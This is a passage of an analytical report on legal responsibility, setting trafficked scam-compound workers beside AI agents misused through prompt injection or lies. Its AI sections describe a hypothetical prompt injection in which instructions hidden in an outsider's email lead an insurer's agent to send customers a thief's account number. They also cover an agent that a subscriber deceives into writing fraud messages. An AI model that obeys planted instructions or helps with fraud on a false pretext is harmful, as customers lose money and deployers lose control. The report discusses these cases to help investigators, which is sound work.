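In late 2026 police forces were still counting far more suspects than victims. A joint South Korean and Cambodian task force detained 289 suspects and rescued ten people in its first year, according to The Korea Times' *Joint team of Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026). These totals do not show how many workers had a choice, because police may have counted coerced scammers among the 289. Reports of South Koreans held in scam-related cases in Cambodia fell from 477 before the task force began to 33 in the year after. The fall may mean that fewer people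 are being held, but it does not show that anyone properly screened those who came out.

For many foreign workers in Cambodia, the closing of the compounds did not lead to an assessment of whether they had been trafficked. Early in 2026, suspected compound workers left in large numbers after the arrest of a businessman accused of running compounds. Amnesty International warned that many of them might be trafficking victims, according to JURIST's *South Koreans allegedly involved in scam operations sent home from Cambodia* (2026). In June, thousands were stranded in Phnom Penh, according to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026).

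### What an AI agent's records can show

Fear does not stop an AI agent from answering an investigator, but its answer is weak evidence. If asked why it sent the false payment details in case B, the agent generates new text that may sound plausible without matching what happened, so the investigator needs records made at the time.

The investigator first looks for the agent's instructions, including the standing orders the insurer gave it at setup and anything an employee asked it to do that day. If an employee told it to send customers a new account number, the controller may be inside the company. The investigator also needs everything the agent read before it acted. In case B that includes the outsider's email in its original form, because planted instructions may be in a part of the message that people don't normally see.

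A log of the agent's tool calls records what it did next. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a customer list or sending an email, and a good log gives the time and content of each call. If the agent opened the outsider's email, then fetched the customer list, then sent 4,000 messages with an account number that appears nowhere else in the insurer's files, that sequence would be strong evidence of a prompt injection.

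Investigators also need to know who could write to the places the agent read from. Anyone can send an email to a public address, so a planted instruction in that inbox does little to identify its author. If the same instruction appeared in an internal document that only twelve employees could edit, investigators would start with those twelve and anyone who might have used their accounts.

To test whether a suspicious email caused an agent to send false details, engineers can run a copy of the agent many times with the email and many times without it. If the copy sends the false details only when the email is present, the email probably caused the harm. A single run proves little because an agent may act differently from one run to the next. The test is also weaker if the developer has changed the model since the incident.

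In principle, an investigator can know more about the agent's situation than about a trafficked person's, because everything that reached the agent during the task was data the deployer could have saved. Nobody has a comparable record of what the man in case A said to the woman over several months. But even a complete log in case C, which would show the request for fraud messages and the false story about a course, would not prove that the subscriber typed them rather than someone else using his account.

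If the insurer kept only its outgoing mail, the investigator would see the 4,000 false messages but not what caused them. A planted instruction, a dishonest employee or an error by the agent could have produced them, and the customers would be unable to tell which. Other records might help. The software company may have stored the text it processed, and the banks know which account received the 120,000 euros. The bank records could lead to the thief, but they would not show how the thief got the agent to send the messages.

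Records can also be unreliable because of who keeps them. In *Brecani* the prosecution examined the defendant's phone, but in case B the log would come from the insurer, which has an interest in what it shows. A copy held by someone else, which the insurer could not alter, would be more convincing.

### False claims of outside control

Defendants claimed that someone else had controlled their computers long before AI agents existed. In *R v Caffrey*, an English case from 2003, prosecutors accused a nineteen-year-old of a 2001 attack that disrupted the computer systems of the Port of Houston in Texas. Both sides accepted that the attack came from his computer, but he said that other people had taken control of it with a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. The prosecution's expert found no trace of one. The defence answered that the program could have deleted itself, and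 the jury acquitted him.

English juries give no reasons, so the verdict does not establish that a Trojan existed, but it shows how hard it is to rebut a claim when the evidence for it has supposedly vanished. Courts cannot simply dismiss such claims, because outsiders do take over computers, but they can ask what else would be true if the story were right. Investigators might look for connections from the supposed attacker, for other victims of the same program, or for signs that the defendant was typing at the time. The prosecution in *Brecani* took much the same approach. It could not observe what the Albanian gang had said to the defendant, but it could check whether he had made the journeys he described.

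A company that falsely blames a prompt injection should be easier to catch, provided it kept full records. Planted instructions work only if the agent reads them, so they must appear somewhere in its input. If a complete and reliable log contains no such instructions, the claim fails. A company without a log can say, as the defendant in *Caffrey* did, that the evidence has disappeared, but often the company itself will have chosen not to keep it.

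People also lie about trafficking. The Migration Observatory's *Migrants and modern slavery protection in the UK* explains that Britain can withhold protection and support from someone who knowingly lied about their case. The authorities should use that power with care, because an inconsistent story is not necessarily a lie. In *V.C.L. and A.N.*, a social worker said that trafficked children rarely give entirely consistent accounts to different professionals, and a psychologist attributed minor inconsistencies in the London boy's story to post-traumatic stress.

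### Who should have to prove it

Under the English trafficking defence, the defendant must first put forward some evidence that the defence applies, and a bare claim is not enough. The prosecution must then disprove it to the criminal standard, which means the jury must be sure that it does not apply.

The main argument for this rule is that the trafficker often holds the best evidence. A woman in a webcam house may have no copy of the debt ledger or the threats, while the police can seize phones, obtain bank records and ask foreign forces for help. A prosecutor can object that the police cannot search a compound abroad, so an invented story about one may be impossible to disprove. That risk is real, but *Brecani* shows that a prosecution can meet the burden, and shifting it to defendants would mean imprisoning people because they cannot obtain evidence that their traffickers control. The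 state should keep the burden when a person's liberty is at stake.

A company that deploys an agent is much better placed to prove what happened. It decides what to record, and its customers usually cannot see inside its systems. If the sixty customers in case B sued, a court could reasonably start from the fact that the emails came from the insurer and require it to show that an outsider had caused them. If the insurer had kept no usable record, it should bear the consequences.

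If a small firm's supplier holds the detailed logs and will not release them, courts have reason to order the supplier to produce them, since the firm's customers have even less access. In a criminal trial, the prosecution should still have to prove its case against a company, because the presumption of innocence does not depend on how good the defendant's records are. Proof that an outsider planted the instructions establishes who controlled the agent, but the company using the agent may still be liable for failing to guard against the attack.

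### Counting the two kinds of mistake

Suppose 1,000 people leave a scam compound, 700 of whom the operators had coerced and 300 of whom had worked willingly. Officials screen everyone, recognising 60 percent of the coerced workers as victims and wrongly clearing 10 percent of the willing ones. These invented numbers illustrate how a system that seems cautious can go wrong.

| | Cleared as victims | Treated as offenders | Total |
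|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Willing | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The officials excuse 30 offenders and treat 280 victims as offenders, so slightly more than half of the 550 people facing prosecution are victims. Checking only the people they cleared would make the officials look accurate, because 93 percent of that group are victims.

If the officials believed more people, they might recognise 80 percent of the coerced workers but wrongly clear 20 percent of the willing ones. They would then miss 140 victims and excuse 60 offenders. Compared with the stricter screening, that spares 140 more victims and excuses 30 more offenders. The stricter screening would be the better choice only if a government considered excusing an offender almost five times as bad as punishing a victim.

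The result depends heavily on how many people the operators coerced. If the figure were only 200 out of 1,000, the original screening would miss 80 victims and excuse 80 offenders. OHCHR cites independent investigations that found most people released from scam operations had been trafficked, so the first version is probably more accurate for people leaving the compounds in South-East Asia. It may not fit a group the police arrested on suspicion of running the fraud.

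In case A, failing to recognize a victim is the worse mistake, because the woman could go to prison for acts she had no real choice about. If the investigators wrongly believe her, a willing offender avoids punishment for now, but in many legal systems prosecutors can reopen a dropped case when new evidence appears. Wrongly clearing her is more serious if she recruited a friend, as she did here, because the friend may have suffered from what she did. The same applies to compound workers who supervised others.

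In case B, unlike case A, the worse mistake is to wrongly accept that an outsider controlled the agent. The insurer may then avoid a claim it should have paid, and sixty customers could be left with an average loss of 2,000 euros each. If the investigator wrongly rejects that explanation, the insurer pays 120,000 euros for something an outsider caused. That is unfair to the insurer, but it can spread the cost more easily than a customer can, and nobody goes to prison. A wrong rejection may also lead the insurer to leave its inbox open to the same attack. If the investigator blames a particular employee for the emails, she could lose her job and perhaps her liberty, so she should have the same protection against a mistaken finding as the woman in case A.

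## Deciding whether apparent consent counts

Suppose investigators in case A prove that the man runs the webcam house, controls the woman's account and keeps the record of her debt. His lawyer could accept all of this and argue that she agreed to it, because she answered his offer, moved in and went online every evening. If that agreement counts, he is a harsh employer, and she is a willing performer who may have committed an offence.

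### The rule in Article 3

Article 3(b) of the Palermo Protocol makes an adult's consent to the "intended exploitation" irrelevant once the trafficker has used any of the means listed in its definition of trafficking. Article 3(c) does not require any of those means when the victim is a child.

A court would therefore start with age. If the person was under eighteen when someone recruited or harboured her, her agreement cannot change the result. If she was an adult, the court has to decide whether the accused used one of the means. If he did not, her consent counts and he did not traffic her, though he may have broken other laws, such as wage laws.

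The court looks at what the alleged trafficker did, so it doesn't have to measure how willing the alleged victim felt, which would be difficult months later. A signed contract does not help a trafficker who got the signature by lying about the terms.

The trafficker must have used the means to carry out one of the acts in the definition, but he need not have used it from the first day, since an act such as harbouring can last for months. If a man honestly rents a woman a room and later threatens her to make her stay and keep performing for his profit, he harbours her by threats from then on. Her agreement to move in is not consent to what he did later.

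### Willingness to be exploited and willingness to offend

Article 3(b) concerns only consent to exploitation and does not mention willingness to commit a crime. Lawyers can easily confuse the two when the exploitation consists of committing crimes.

A man in a scam compound may agree to work sixteen hours a day without pay until he clears a debt. If the guards will not let him out, his agreement is irrelevant and he is a victim of trafficking. He may also have been happy to cheat strangers, but a prosecutor should not conclude from this that nobody trafficked him, because willingness to cheat is not evidence that he could leave.

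His lawyer can make the opposite mistake of treating Article 3 as a defence to fraud. The article defines a crime that other people committed against him. Even if he proves that he could not leave, whether he is guilty of fraud for the messages he wrote depends on how his country's law excuses victims.

### When hardship becomes a means of trafficking

Courts recognise force and outright lies more easily than the abuse of vulnerability. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which helps states apply the Protocol, advises police, prosecutors and judges on this in its *Guidance Note on ‘abuse of a position of vulnerability’* (2012). Under the note, poverty, a disability or an irregular immigration status is not enough by itself to establish abuse. The prosecution must also prove that someone intentionally took advantage of it to recruit or keep the person for exploitation. The victim must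 have believed that submitting was her only real or acceptable option, and that belief must have been reasonable given her characteristics and circumstances.

A trafficker may exploit a vulnerability the victim already had, or create one. UNODC mentions drug addiction, romantic attachment and religious ritual as ways of making someone dependent.

The guidance also requires the abuse to be serious enough to negate the victim's consent. This makes the rule partly circular. Consent is irrelevant once a trafficker has abused a victim's vulnerability, but a court can find such abuse only after deciding that her consent was not genuine. Evidence that the victim seemed content doesn't help the defence if the trafficker used violence, but it can defeat a case that rests on vulnerability, because it suggests that she had an acceptable alternative.

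To judge whether the woman in case A reasonably believes she cannot leave, a court would want to know how the man calculated her debt, whether her work ever reduced it, and what happened to other women who left owing him money. If rent and charges rise as fast as her earnings, she has little reason to expect she could ever pay him off. If two housemates had moved out and were repaying him in instalments, the prosecution would have a much weaker case.

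Courts do not have to answer these questions in every country. UNODC's *Abuse of a position of vulnerability and other “means”* (2013) compares countries that treat abuse of vulnerability very differently. Belgium does not require any means for its basic trafficking offence, even when the victim is an adult, and treats abuse of vulnerability as a reason for a heavier sentence. American federal law on the sex trafficking of adults requires force, fraud or coercion, so a prosecutor cannot convict a man under it by proving only that he took advantage of a woman's poverty.

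Courts also disagree about whether the trafficker must take the initiative. In a case that reached the Dutch Supreme Court in 2009, Chinese men without residence permits had asked a restaurant owner for work, and they worked long hours for very low pay. The lower courts acquitted him, reasoning that abuse required the employer to take the initiative. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and held that knowing about the circumstances that made the men vulnerable could be enough. On that reading, a webcam operator cannot escape liability just because the performer contacted him first.

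Apparent consent tends to affect trials even where the statute is clear. UNODC's *The Role of ‘Consent’ in the Trafficking in Persons Protocol* (2014) found wide support among legal practitioners for the principle in Article 3(b) that consent is irrelevant when means such as coercion or deception were used. It also found that signs of consent still affected which cases went ahead and how they ended. A jury that sees a woman laughing in a video may doubt that anyone controlled her, whatever the judge tells them about consent. UNODC's *The issue of consent* (2019), a module for university lecturers, points out that people used to long hours and poor conditions may seem to accept exploitation because it differs little from what they know.

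### Threats and offers

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick argued that whether pressure undermines a choice depends on what would otherwise have happened. A threat makes someone worse off if he refuses than he would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes him better off if he accepts.

One of Nozick's examples is close to forced criminality. A dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for 20 dollars says he will supply them today only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick counts this as a threat, because the addict would lose a supply he could expect. If a stranger made the same proposal after the police arrested the usual dealer, Nozick would count it as an offer, because the addict would have no supply to lose.

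"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires, and these can differ. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a man every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the man does something for him. This is better than what usually happens, but morality requires that the man not be beaten at all. Nozick suggested judging the proposal against whichever of the two courses of events the recipient would prefer. The man would prefer not to be beaten, so by this test the proposal is a threat.

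Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) draws on court decisions to argue that coercion has two parts. The proposal must be wrongful, usually because it threatens to leave someone worse off than he has a right to be, and the person must have no reasonable alternative to accepting it. A patient who will die without an operation has no reasonable alternative to surgery, but the surgeon does not coerce him by proposing it, because the proposal is not wrongful.

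On Wertheimer's account, the debt in case A counts against the man only if he is using it wrongfully. A landlord may ask for rent that a tenant owes. But if the man has invented charges, or refuses to release her earnings, he is threatening to withhold what is already hers unless she keeps streaming.

Article 3 covers more than either theory. Under both theories, a man who finds a homeless woman and offers her a bed in return for degrading work, without threatening her, has made her an offer. He could still be abusing her vulnerability. The wider rule makes sense because the Protocol focuses on the person who profits. A court can hold that he had no right to take advantage of her situation without finding that his proposal took away her power to choose.

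### Reasons that someone else planted

Some traffickers hardly need threats. A man may spend a year persuading his girlfriend that performing for strangers proves her love for him, until she does it for reasons she regards as her own. Philosophers have invented much purer versions of this case in their work on free will.

Derk Pereboom presented the best-known manipulation argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He describes four versions of a case in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists produce his selfish reasoning moment by moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his upbringing trained him to do so before he was old enough to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. In all four, he acts on desires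 he endorses and can respond to reasons, which many philosophers consider enough for responsibility. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible when the scientists control him, that no difference between one version and the next makes him responsible, and that the ordinary Plum is therefore not responsible either.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) compares two philosophers. Ann became devoted to her work over many years. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things too, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Ann and Beth now think alike and work equally hard. Mele argues that Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not, since the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to shape her own values. If he is right, nobody can tell whether a person is acting autonomously without knowing how she came to want what she now wants.

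Other philosophers hold that a manipulated person can be responsible. Harry Frankfurt thought that even if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person could be responsible for acting on it if she identified with it, because nobody chooses the influences that form them. Michael McKenna replied to Pereboom in 2008 by taking the cases in the opposite order, starting with the ordinary Plum. It is an open question whether this Plum is responsible. If no step between the cases makes a difference, it must also be an open question whether the Plum controlled by scientists is responsible.

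McKenna's reply works well against an argument about free will in general, but accepting it means doubting a strong intuition about the scientists' victim. Mele's view is more useful to a court because judges can investigate how a man isolated and pressured his girlfriend, but not whether the universe is deterministic.

A court can convict the boyfriend without choosing between these philosophers. They disagree about whether the manipulated person is responsible for what she does. Under Article 3(b), the manipulator cannot rely on her agreement, even if Frankfurt is right about her. Their dispute matters more when the woman herself is on trial.

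### People who knew that the work was illegal

Some people travel to a scam compound suspecting or knowing that the work is fraud. They expect to earn money and go home, but find out on arrival that the operators will not let them leave. A prosecutor may feel that they agreed to what happened to them.

People who agreed to commit fraud for a salary are still victims of trafficking under Article 3 if the recruiter lied about pay and freedom in order to exploit them, or if the operators then used force to keep them working. They did not agree to work unpaid behind a locked gate, and their willingness to commit fraud does not remove the law's protection against trafficking.

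Australia's High Court considered a similar argument about sex work in *R v Tang* (2008). Five women from Thailand had knowingly agreed to do sex work in a Melbourne brothel. Each then owed more than 40,000 Australian dollars, which she had to work off by seeing customers six days a week. The brothel owner kept their passports. Nobody locked them in, but they had little money or English and no safe way to go to the authorities. The court restored the owner's convictions for slavery offences and held that a person can be a slave even if she consented. The charge was slavery, so the court was not applying Article 3, but it likewise refused to let the women's initial agreement excuse everything the owner did afterwards.

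The workers' own guilt depends heavily on dates. A man may have sent fraud messages willingly for two weeks, then kept sending them out of fear after the guards took his passport. Investigators who record only that he "joined voluntarily" miss that change. His pay and movements can help show when he was acting freely. Someone who collected commission every month and came back from a holiday abroad will find it hard to show that anyone was holding him.

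### Fraud schools without walls

In Nigeria and Ghana, fraudsters run informal schools, known as "hustle kingdoms", that teach young men hacking and romance fraud. allAfrica's *Forced Labour in West African Cybercrime Academies* (2026), by the cybercrime researcher Suleman Lazarus, describes how learners can be unable to leave even though nobody has locked them up. Lazarus studied the case files of 12 people convicted in Nigeria, observed their court proceedings and talked to three officers who had worked on the cases.

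The schools charge no upfront fee but take a share of learners' later earnings, so learners are in something like debt from their first day. The head of the school, called the chairman, restricts where learners go and bans contact with the outside world. Learners get food but no money, and the chairman does not tell them how much their frauds have earned. He also makes them swear oaths that draw on juju, a traditional West African spiritual practice. One eighteen-year-old said the chairman had sworn that anyone who left or contacted an outsider would suffer lasting spiritual harm, and that their family would too.

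A judge can find that the threat worked without believing in the curse. Under UNODC's guidance, the learner's belief that he has no acceptable option must be reasonable in light of his own situation, and the guidance lists ritual among the ways of creating vulnerability. His isolation also matters, because if he cannot telephone home, he cannot find out whether others left unharmed.

Courts have accepted evidence of juju rituals when the victims were women in prostitution. *Prostitution and violence against women and girls* (Alsalem, 2024), a report by a UN special rapporteur, describes traffickers using juju to convince victims that they or their families will suffer if they escape or go to the police. In 2018 an English jury convicted a nurse who had bound Nigerian women with such rituals before sending them to Germany to sell sex. Under UNODC's guidance, the type of exploitation should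 make no difference to whether a court finds an abuse of vulnerability, so the same kind of ritual should count when the victim is a young man who writes fraud messages.

Twelve files cannot show how common coercion is in the schools, and someone on trial for fraud has a motive to say that he was afraid to leave. Some learners surely wanted the training. Investigators can check part of a defendant's account, for instance by looking for calls home during the months when the school supposedly banned them.

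Much of this analysis is unnecessary for the youngest learners. Lazarus reports that recruits are typically 16 to 32. If a chairman recruits a sixteen-year-old in order to exploit him, Article 3(c) makes that trafficking even if the boy asked to join and never swore an oath.

### The objection that the rule erases women's choices

The wording of Article 3(b) came out of a conflict over prostitution. PLRI's *Who gets to choose?* examines two groups that lobbied the negotiators, the Human Rights Caucus and the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women. The coalition regarded all prostitution as exploitation and wanted a definition that applied regardless of consent. The caucus wanted to limit trafficking to cases of force, deception or similar abuse, so that adults could choose sex work. The final text was a compromise that makes consent irrelevant only where someone used one of the means.

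Critics think the debate also rested on a stereotype. Opinio Juris' *The Implications of Gender and “Consent”* (2021) traces the stereotype to old "white slave" stories and reports the argument that consent became an issue mainly because negotiators were picturing a young woman in sexual slavery. That may help explain why courts are slower to see a man in a fraud school as a victim.

Sex workers' organisations object that officials who ignore consent treat every woman in the industry as a victim, whatever she says about her own life. Amnesty International made a similar complaint in *The CEDAW Committee’s New General Recommendation on Human Trafficking* (2021). It welcomed the recommendation's attention to poverty and labour rights but accused the committee of helping to confuse sex work with trafficking. Amnesty argued that this confusion denies sex workers the ability to make decisions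 about their lives and speak for themselves, and gives cover to officials who misuse anti-trafficking measures. It had found authorities in Buenos Aires using such measures to punish and extort sex workers.

The usual reply is that the Protocol already respects adults' choices, because it disregards consent only after somebody has proved a means of trafficking, such as force or deception. If a woman works for a webcam studio and nobody has forced her, deceived her or taken advantage of her, her consent counts in full.

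That reply is right about the text, but how much it protects her depends on how strictly courts read the means requirement. All the Colombian webcam models Human Rights Watch interviewed had chosen the work, and all had been surprised by or misled about some of its conditions. If any false statement by a recruiter were enough, a court could declare all of them trafficked. UNODC guards against this by requiring the means to be serious enough to invalidate consent, and warns that a loose reading would weaken the concept of trafficking. Countries that drop the means requirement for adults cannot give this reply. It also doesn't help a woman arrested in a raid who has to wait for a court to hear that she was working by choice.

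Alsalem rejects the idea that prostitution can be ordinary work. She describes it as a system of violence, includes pornography as "filmed prostitution", and declines to use the term "sex work", although some of the people she consulted preferred it. She drew on about 300 submissions and on consultations with 86 experts and women with experience of prostitution. These contain extensive evidence of abuse, including the debts and withheld documents also found in trafficking cases. However, submissions do not show how typical that abuse is, and by her definition prostitution is violent even when a particular woman reports no abuse.

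Both sides have reasons not to prosecute the woman in case A for performing. Amnesty objects to punishing sex workers, and Alsalem says that prosecuting women in prostitution makes the violence worse. Where performing is a crime, a woman who says she chose the work is in effect confessing, while one who says she was trafficked may go free. This gives a woman who did choose the work a reason to deny it. Repealing the offence would remove that reason, and the authorities could still prosecute anyone who forced a woman to perform.

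### Why an AI agent's compliance is not consent

A person who consents gives up a claim she would otherwise have, as when a patient allows a surgeon to do something that would normally be an assault. An AI agent that follows an instruction gives up no such claim, since the law gives it none. Its compliance also mostly shows that its training worked, because developers train models to follow instructions.

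Some people think that AI systems may have interests of their own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats it as an open question what sort of consent Claude can give to research on it. But even if a model had interests, writing a fraud message would be poor evidence that it had agreed to anything.

Mele's distinction between Ann and Beth does not transfer well to AI agents. It separates values a person developed from values someone else installed, but a developer's training produced all of a model's dispositions. A prompt injection normally leaves the model unchanged and gives it a false order, so it resembles a forged letter to a clerk more than brainwashing. Someone who secretly altered the training data would come closer to Mele's brainwashers.

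The consent that matters is that of the people the agent works for. A deployer decides what its agent may do, and an instruction has authority if it stays within those limits and comes from someone with the right to give it, such as a user. An investigator can therefore set aside the agent's apparent willingness and ask what the deployer and user authorised. Unlike the court in case A, the investigator doesn't risk overriding an adult's decision about her own life.

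### Whose instructions the developers recognise

Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic, operators (who use Claude to build products and are called deployers in this report), and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the ranking is not strict. An operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust, and no operator may turn Claude against its users' basic interests.

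Everything else that Claude reads, including documents, search results and tool output, is information. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email containing instructions. Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on its principals' wishes.

OpenAI revised its comparable document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, so that models can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Versions from 2025 ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the user's requests. Quoted text, attachments and tool results had no authority unless someone with authority granted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model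 Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, though the models do not always comply. The documents do not bind a court, but they are useful evidence of what a developer considers correct behaviour. A deployer who has read them knows which instructions the agent is supposed to ignore.

In case B, the outsider had no authority. He was neither the insurer nor one of its users, and his instructions arrived in an email, which both companies treat as information. The insurer authorised its agent to read incoming mail and write to customers, but it authorised no one to send them a thief's account number. The agent's compliance is therefore no evidence of what the insurer wanted.

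The answer is less clear if an employee passes on some authority. Suppose she forwards a supplier's email to the agent and writes, "Please do what they ask." She has given permission for the supplier's instructions, but only as far as she could reasonably have meant it. Her permission would cover updating the supplier's delivery address, but not sending new payment details to 4,000 customers, which she may have had no right to order herself.

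Tracing authority becomes harder when agents give each other work. Under Anthropic's rules, a Claude agent that directs others acts as their operator or user, while the results they send back are only information. If planted text misleads the directing agent, the others receive a harmful order from a source that looks proper. An investigator has to trace the order back to the person or document it first came from, because passing through agents doesn't add to its authority.

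### When the authority rests on a lie

The man in case C had a subscription, so he was entitled to give the agent tasks. He claimed to want sample messages for a course on recognising fraud. The host may well allow that, but it did not agree to help him cheat people. He got the host's permission by deception, much as a recruiter gets a worker's agreement by lying about the job, and neither can rely on consent obtained that way.

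Claude usually cannot check what people say about themselves, so Anthropic's constitution allows it to act on a sensible reading of the information it has, even if that information later proves false. If someone gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to that person. The principle is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, which would otherwise have to answer for more of what its customers do. "At least part" leaves open how much responsibility remains with the companies.

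How much responsibility a deceived AI agent retains should depend on how believable the story it was told was. Anthropic suggests that its model Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If 950 of the people asking for sample fraud messages teach courses or want to protect themselves, and the other 50 are fraudsters who could find similar examples elsewhere, helping would be defensible. For some tasks, the possible harm is so great that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

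The request can also stop fitting the story. A teacher might need ten messages with the warning signs marked, but almost nobody who asks for 500, each addressed to a named person and containing a working payment link, is preparing a lesson. If the man asks for that, he is still the controller and still lied, but the host can no longer say that its agent helped him because of the lie.

If he had openly asked for messages to cheat pensioners, the companies could not have pointed to a lie. His subscription let him give the agent tasks but not authorise fraud, and under the constitution Claude should refuse to help someone who has clearly shown that he intends to harm others. An agent that complied would not have consented to the fraud or shared his purpose in any sense the law recognises. Its compliance would be evidence that the safeguards had failed, and the log would contain evidence of his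 intent in his own words.

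## Choosing the test that excuses: duress, compulsion or direct consequence

Once a court finds that the man in case A trafficked the woman, her agreement no longer protects him, but she can still be guilty of the streaming offence, depending on how her country's law connects the trafficking to the act. Lawmakers have mainly used three tests. Duress is the general defence for anyone who acts under a serious threat, trafficked or not. A compulsion test excuses a trafficking victim only if someone or something made her commit the act. A consequence test requires only that the act follow directly from the trafficking.

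English law has a version of all three, and they can give different answers on the same facts.

### Duress

English judges have kept duress narrow, partly because a threat is easy to invent. A defendant can rely on it only if:

- someone threatened to kill or seriously injure her, a close relative or a person she was responsible for
- she reasonably believed that refusing would bring the violence at once, or almost at once
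- she committed the offence because of the threat, and a person of ordinary courage might have given in too
- she had no reasonable chance to escape or go to the police
- she had not exposed herself to the threat by choosing to mix with criminals
- the charge is not murder, attempted murder or certain kinds of treason

The rule that duress is never a defence to murder comes from *R v Howe* (1987). Two young men said they had helped to kill because they were afraid of an older, violent man. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the defence because the law should not let someone take an innocent life to save his own.

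The rule about criminal associates took its present form in *R v Hasan* (2005). Hasan worked as a driver for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, a drug dealer with a reputation for violence, had threatened him and his family to make him commit a burglary. The House of Lords restored his conviction. It held that a person who chooses to mix with criminals loses the defence if he ought to have foreseen a risk of violent threats, even if he had no reason to think anyone would order him to commit a crime. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, disagreed on the last point. She reasoned that a woman who stays with a violent man may expect violence without expecting him to force her into crime.

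*Hasan* is a serious obstacle to a duress defence for people who took a job in a scam compound knowing that the work was fraud. If the operators then lock them in, they are trafficking victims, but a court could still reject the defence because they chose to associate with criminals.

Many other victims fail the first requirement on the list, because abuse of vulnerability or power, the most common means of trafficking, need not involve a threat to injure anyone. In 2012, defendants told the Court of Appeal that they had been locked in a cannabis factory, but the court doubted that a threat of imprisonment alone could amount to duress.

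The International Criminal Court is just as strict. In 2021 its judges rejected the duress defence of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander whom the rebels had abducted as a child. They held that an abstract danger is not enough, even if it is always present. *Implementation of the non-punishment principle* (Mullally, 2021), a report by the UN special rapporteur on trafficking, cites the judgment to show how much narrower duress is than the protection that trafficking victims need. A person who has lived under someone's control for a year may obey without hearing a specific threat that day.

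### Compulsion

Article 26 of the Council of Europe's 2005 trafficking convention requires states to "provide for the possibility of not imposing penalties" on victims for unlawful acts they were compelled to commit. A state can comply by allowing prosecutors or judges to be lenient, so the article does not give victims a right to an acquittal.

How much the article protects her depends on the word "compelled", which it does not define. Mullally reports that the OSCE takes the word to cover every situation in which victims act without autonomy because traffickers control them. On that reading, a debt can count as compulsion just as a beating can. A judge used to the duress defence may read the word as requiring threats of violence.

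England and Wales have gone further than Article 26 requires and created a full defence. Under section 45 of the UK Parliament's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2015), an adult is not guilty if:

- a person or her circumstances compelled her to commit the act
- the compulsion resulted from slavery, or from exploitation connected with trafficking
- a reasonable person in the same situation, of her age and sex and with any illness or disability she has, would have had no realistic alternative
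- the offence is not on the list of exclusions in Schedule 4

This test is easier to meet than duress. The defendant need not have faced a threat of death or injury, and the danger does not have to be immediate. The section also does not exclude people who chose to mix with criminals, although a prosecutor can still argue that a reasonable person would have left earlier.

The third item is often the hardest because jurors have to imagine a reasonable person in a situation few of them have known. The section lists the personal characteristics they have to consider, and immigration status, poverty and a belief in curses aren't among them. A defence lawyer has to present those as part of the defendant's "situation".

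### Direct consequence

The UN human rights office published its principles on trafficking in 2002. Principle 7 states that authorities should not detain, charge or prosecute trafficked people for illegal entry or residence, or for unlawful activities that are "a direct consequence of their situation as trafficked persons". A court applying it would need to find only two things:

- the defendant was a trafficked person
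- her unlawful act was a direct consequence of that

Section 45 uses similar words for defendants who were under eighteen at the time of the act. College of Policing's *Section 45 statutory defence*, guidance for officers in England and Wales, notes that a child need not have been compelled. Unlike principle 7, however, section 45 also requires that a reasonable person of the same age, in the same situation, would have done the act. The exclusions in Schedule 4 apply to children too. Mullally considers any test of compulsion wrong for children, since nobody has to prove threats or deception to show that a child was trafficked.

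The difficulty with a consequence test is the word "direct". If a trafficker brings a woman to a foreign city, almost everything she does there is in some sense a consequence of the trafficking, including a theft she commits for her own benefit two years after she escapes. At the other extreme, the streaming in case A is what the man recruited her to do. Modern Slavery PEC, a British research centre, notes that the Act does not define "direct consequence". It is therefore unclear how closely the offence must be connected to the trafficking.

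*Assessment of the Principle of Non-Punishment*, by La Strada International, a European network of anti-trafficking organisations, divides victims' offences into three groups. "Purpose offences" are the crimes that the trafficker exploits the victim for, such as growing cannabis. "Status offences" are mostly breaches of immigration and administrative rules, such as carrying a false passport. The third group covers everything else, including crimes that victims commit to escape. The link to trafficking is easiest to see for purpose offences. For offences in the third group, a court has to look at what happened between the trafficking and the act.

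### Case A under each test

Assume the police have proved that the man abused the woman's vulnerability to exploit her, and that nobody has threatened her with violence. She is charged only for streaming. Her offer to her friend is left out here because it raises separate questions about victims who recruit others.

| Test | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Duress | Whether anyone threatened death or serious injury | She fails, because he used a debt |
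| Council of Europe, Article 26 | Whether national law treats control through debt as compulsion | Uncertain, and she may get only leniency |
| Section 45, adult | Whether a reasonable woman in her place had a realistic alternative | She succeeds if the debt grew whatever she earned, but probably fails if others had left and were paying by instalments |
| Principle 7 | Whether the streaming was a direct consequence of the trafficking | She succeeds, because he trafficked her for it |
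| Section 45, if she were 17 | The direct link, and whether a reasonable 17-year-old would have done the same | She probably succeeds |

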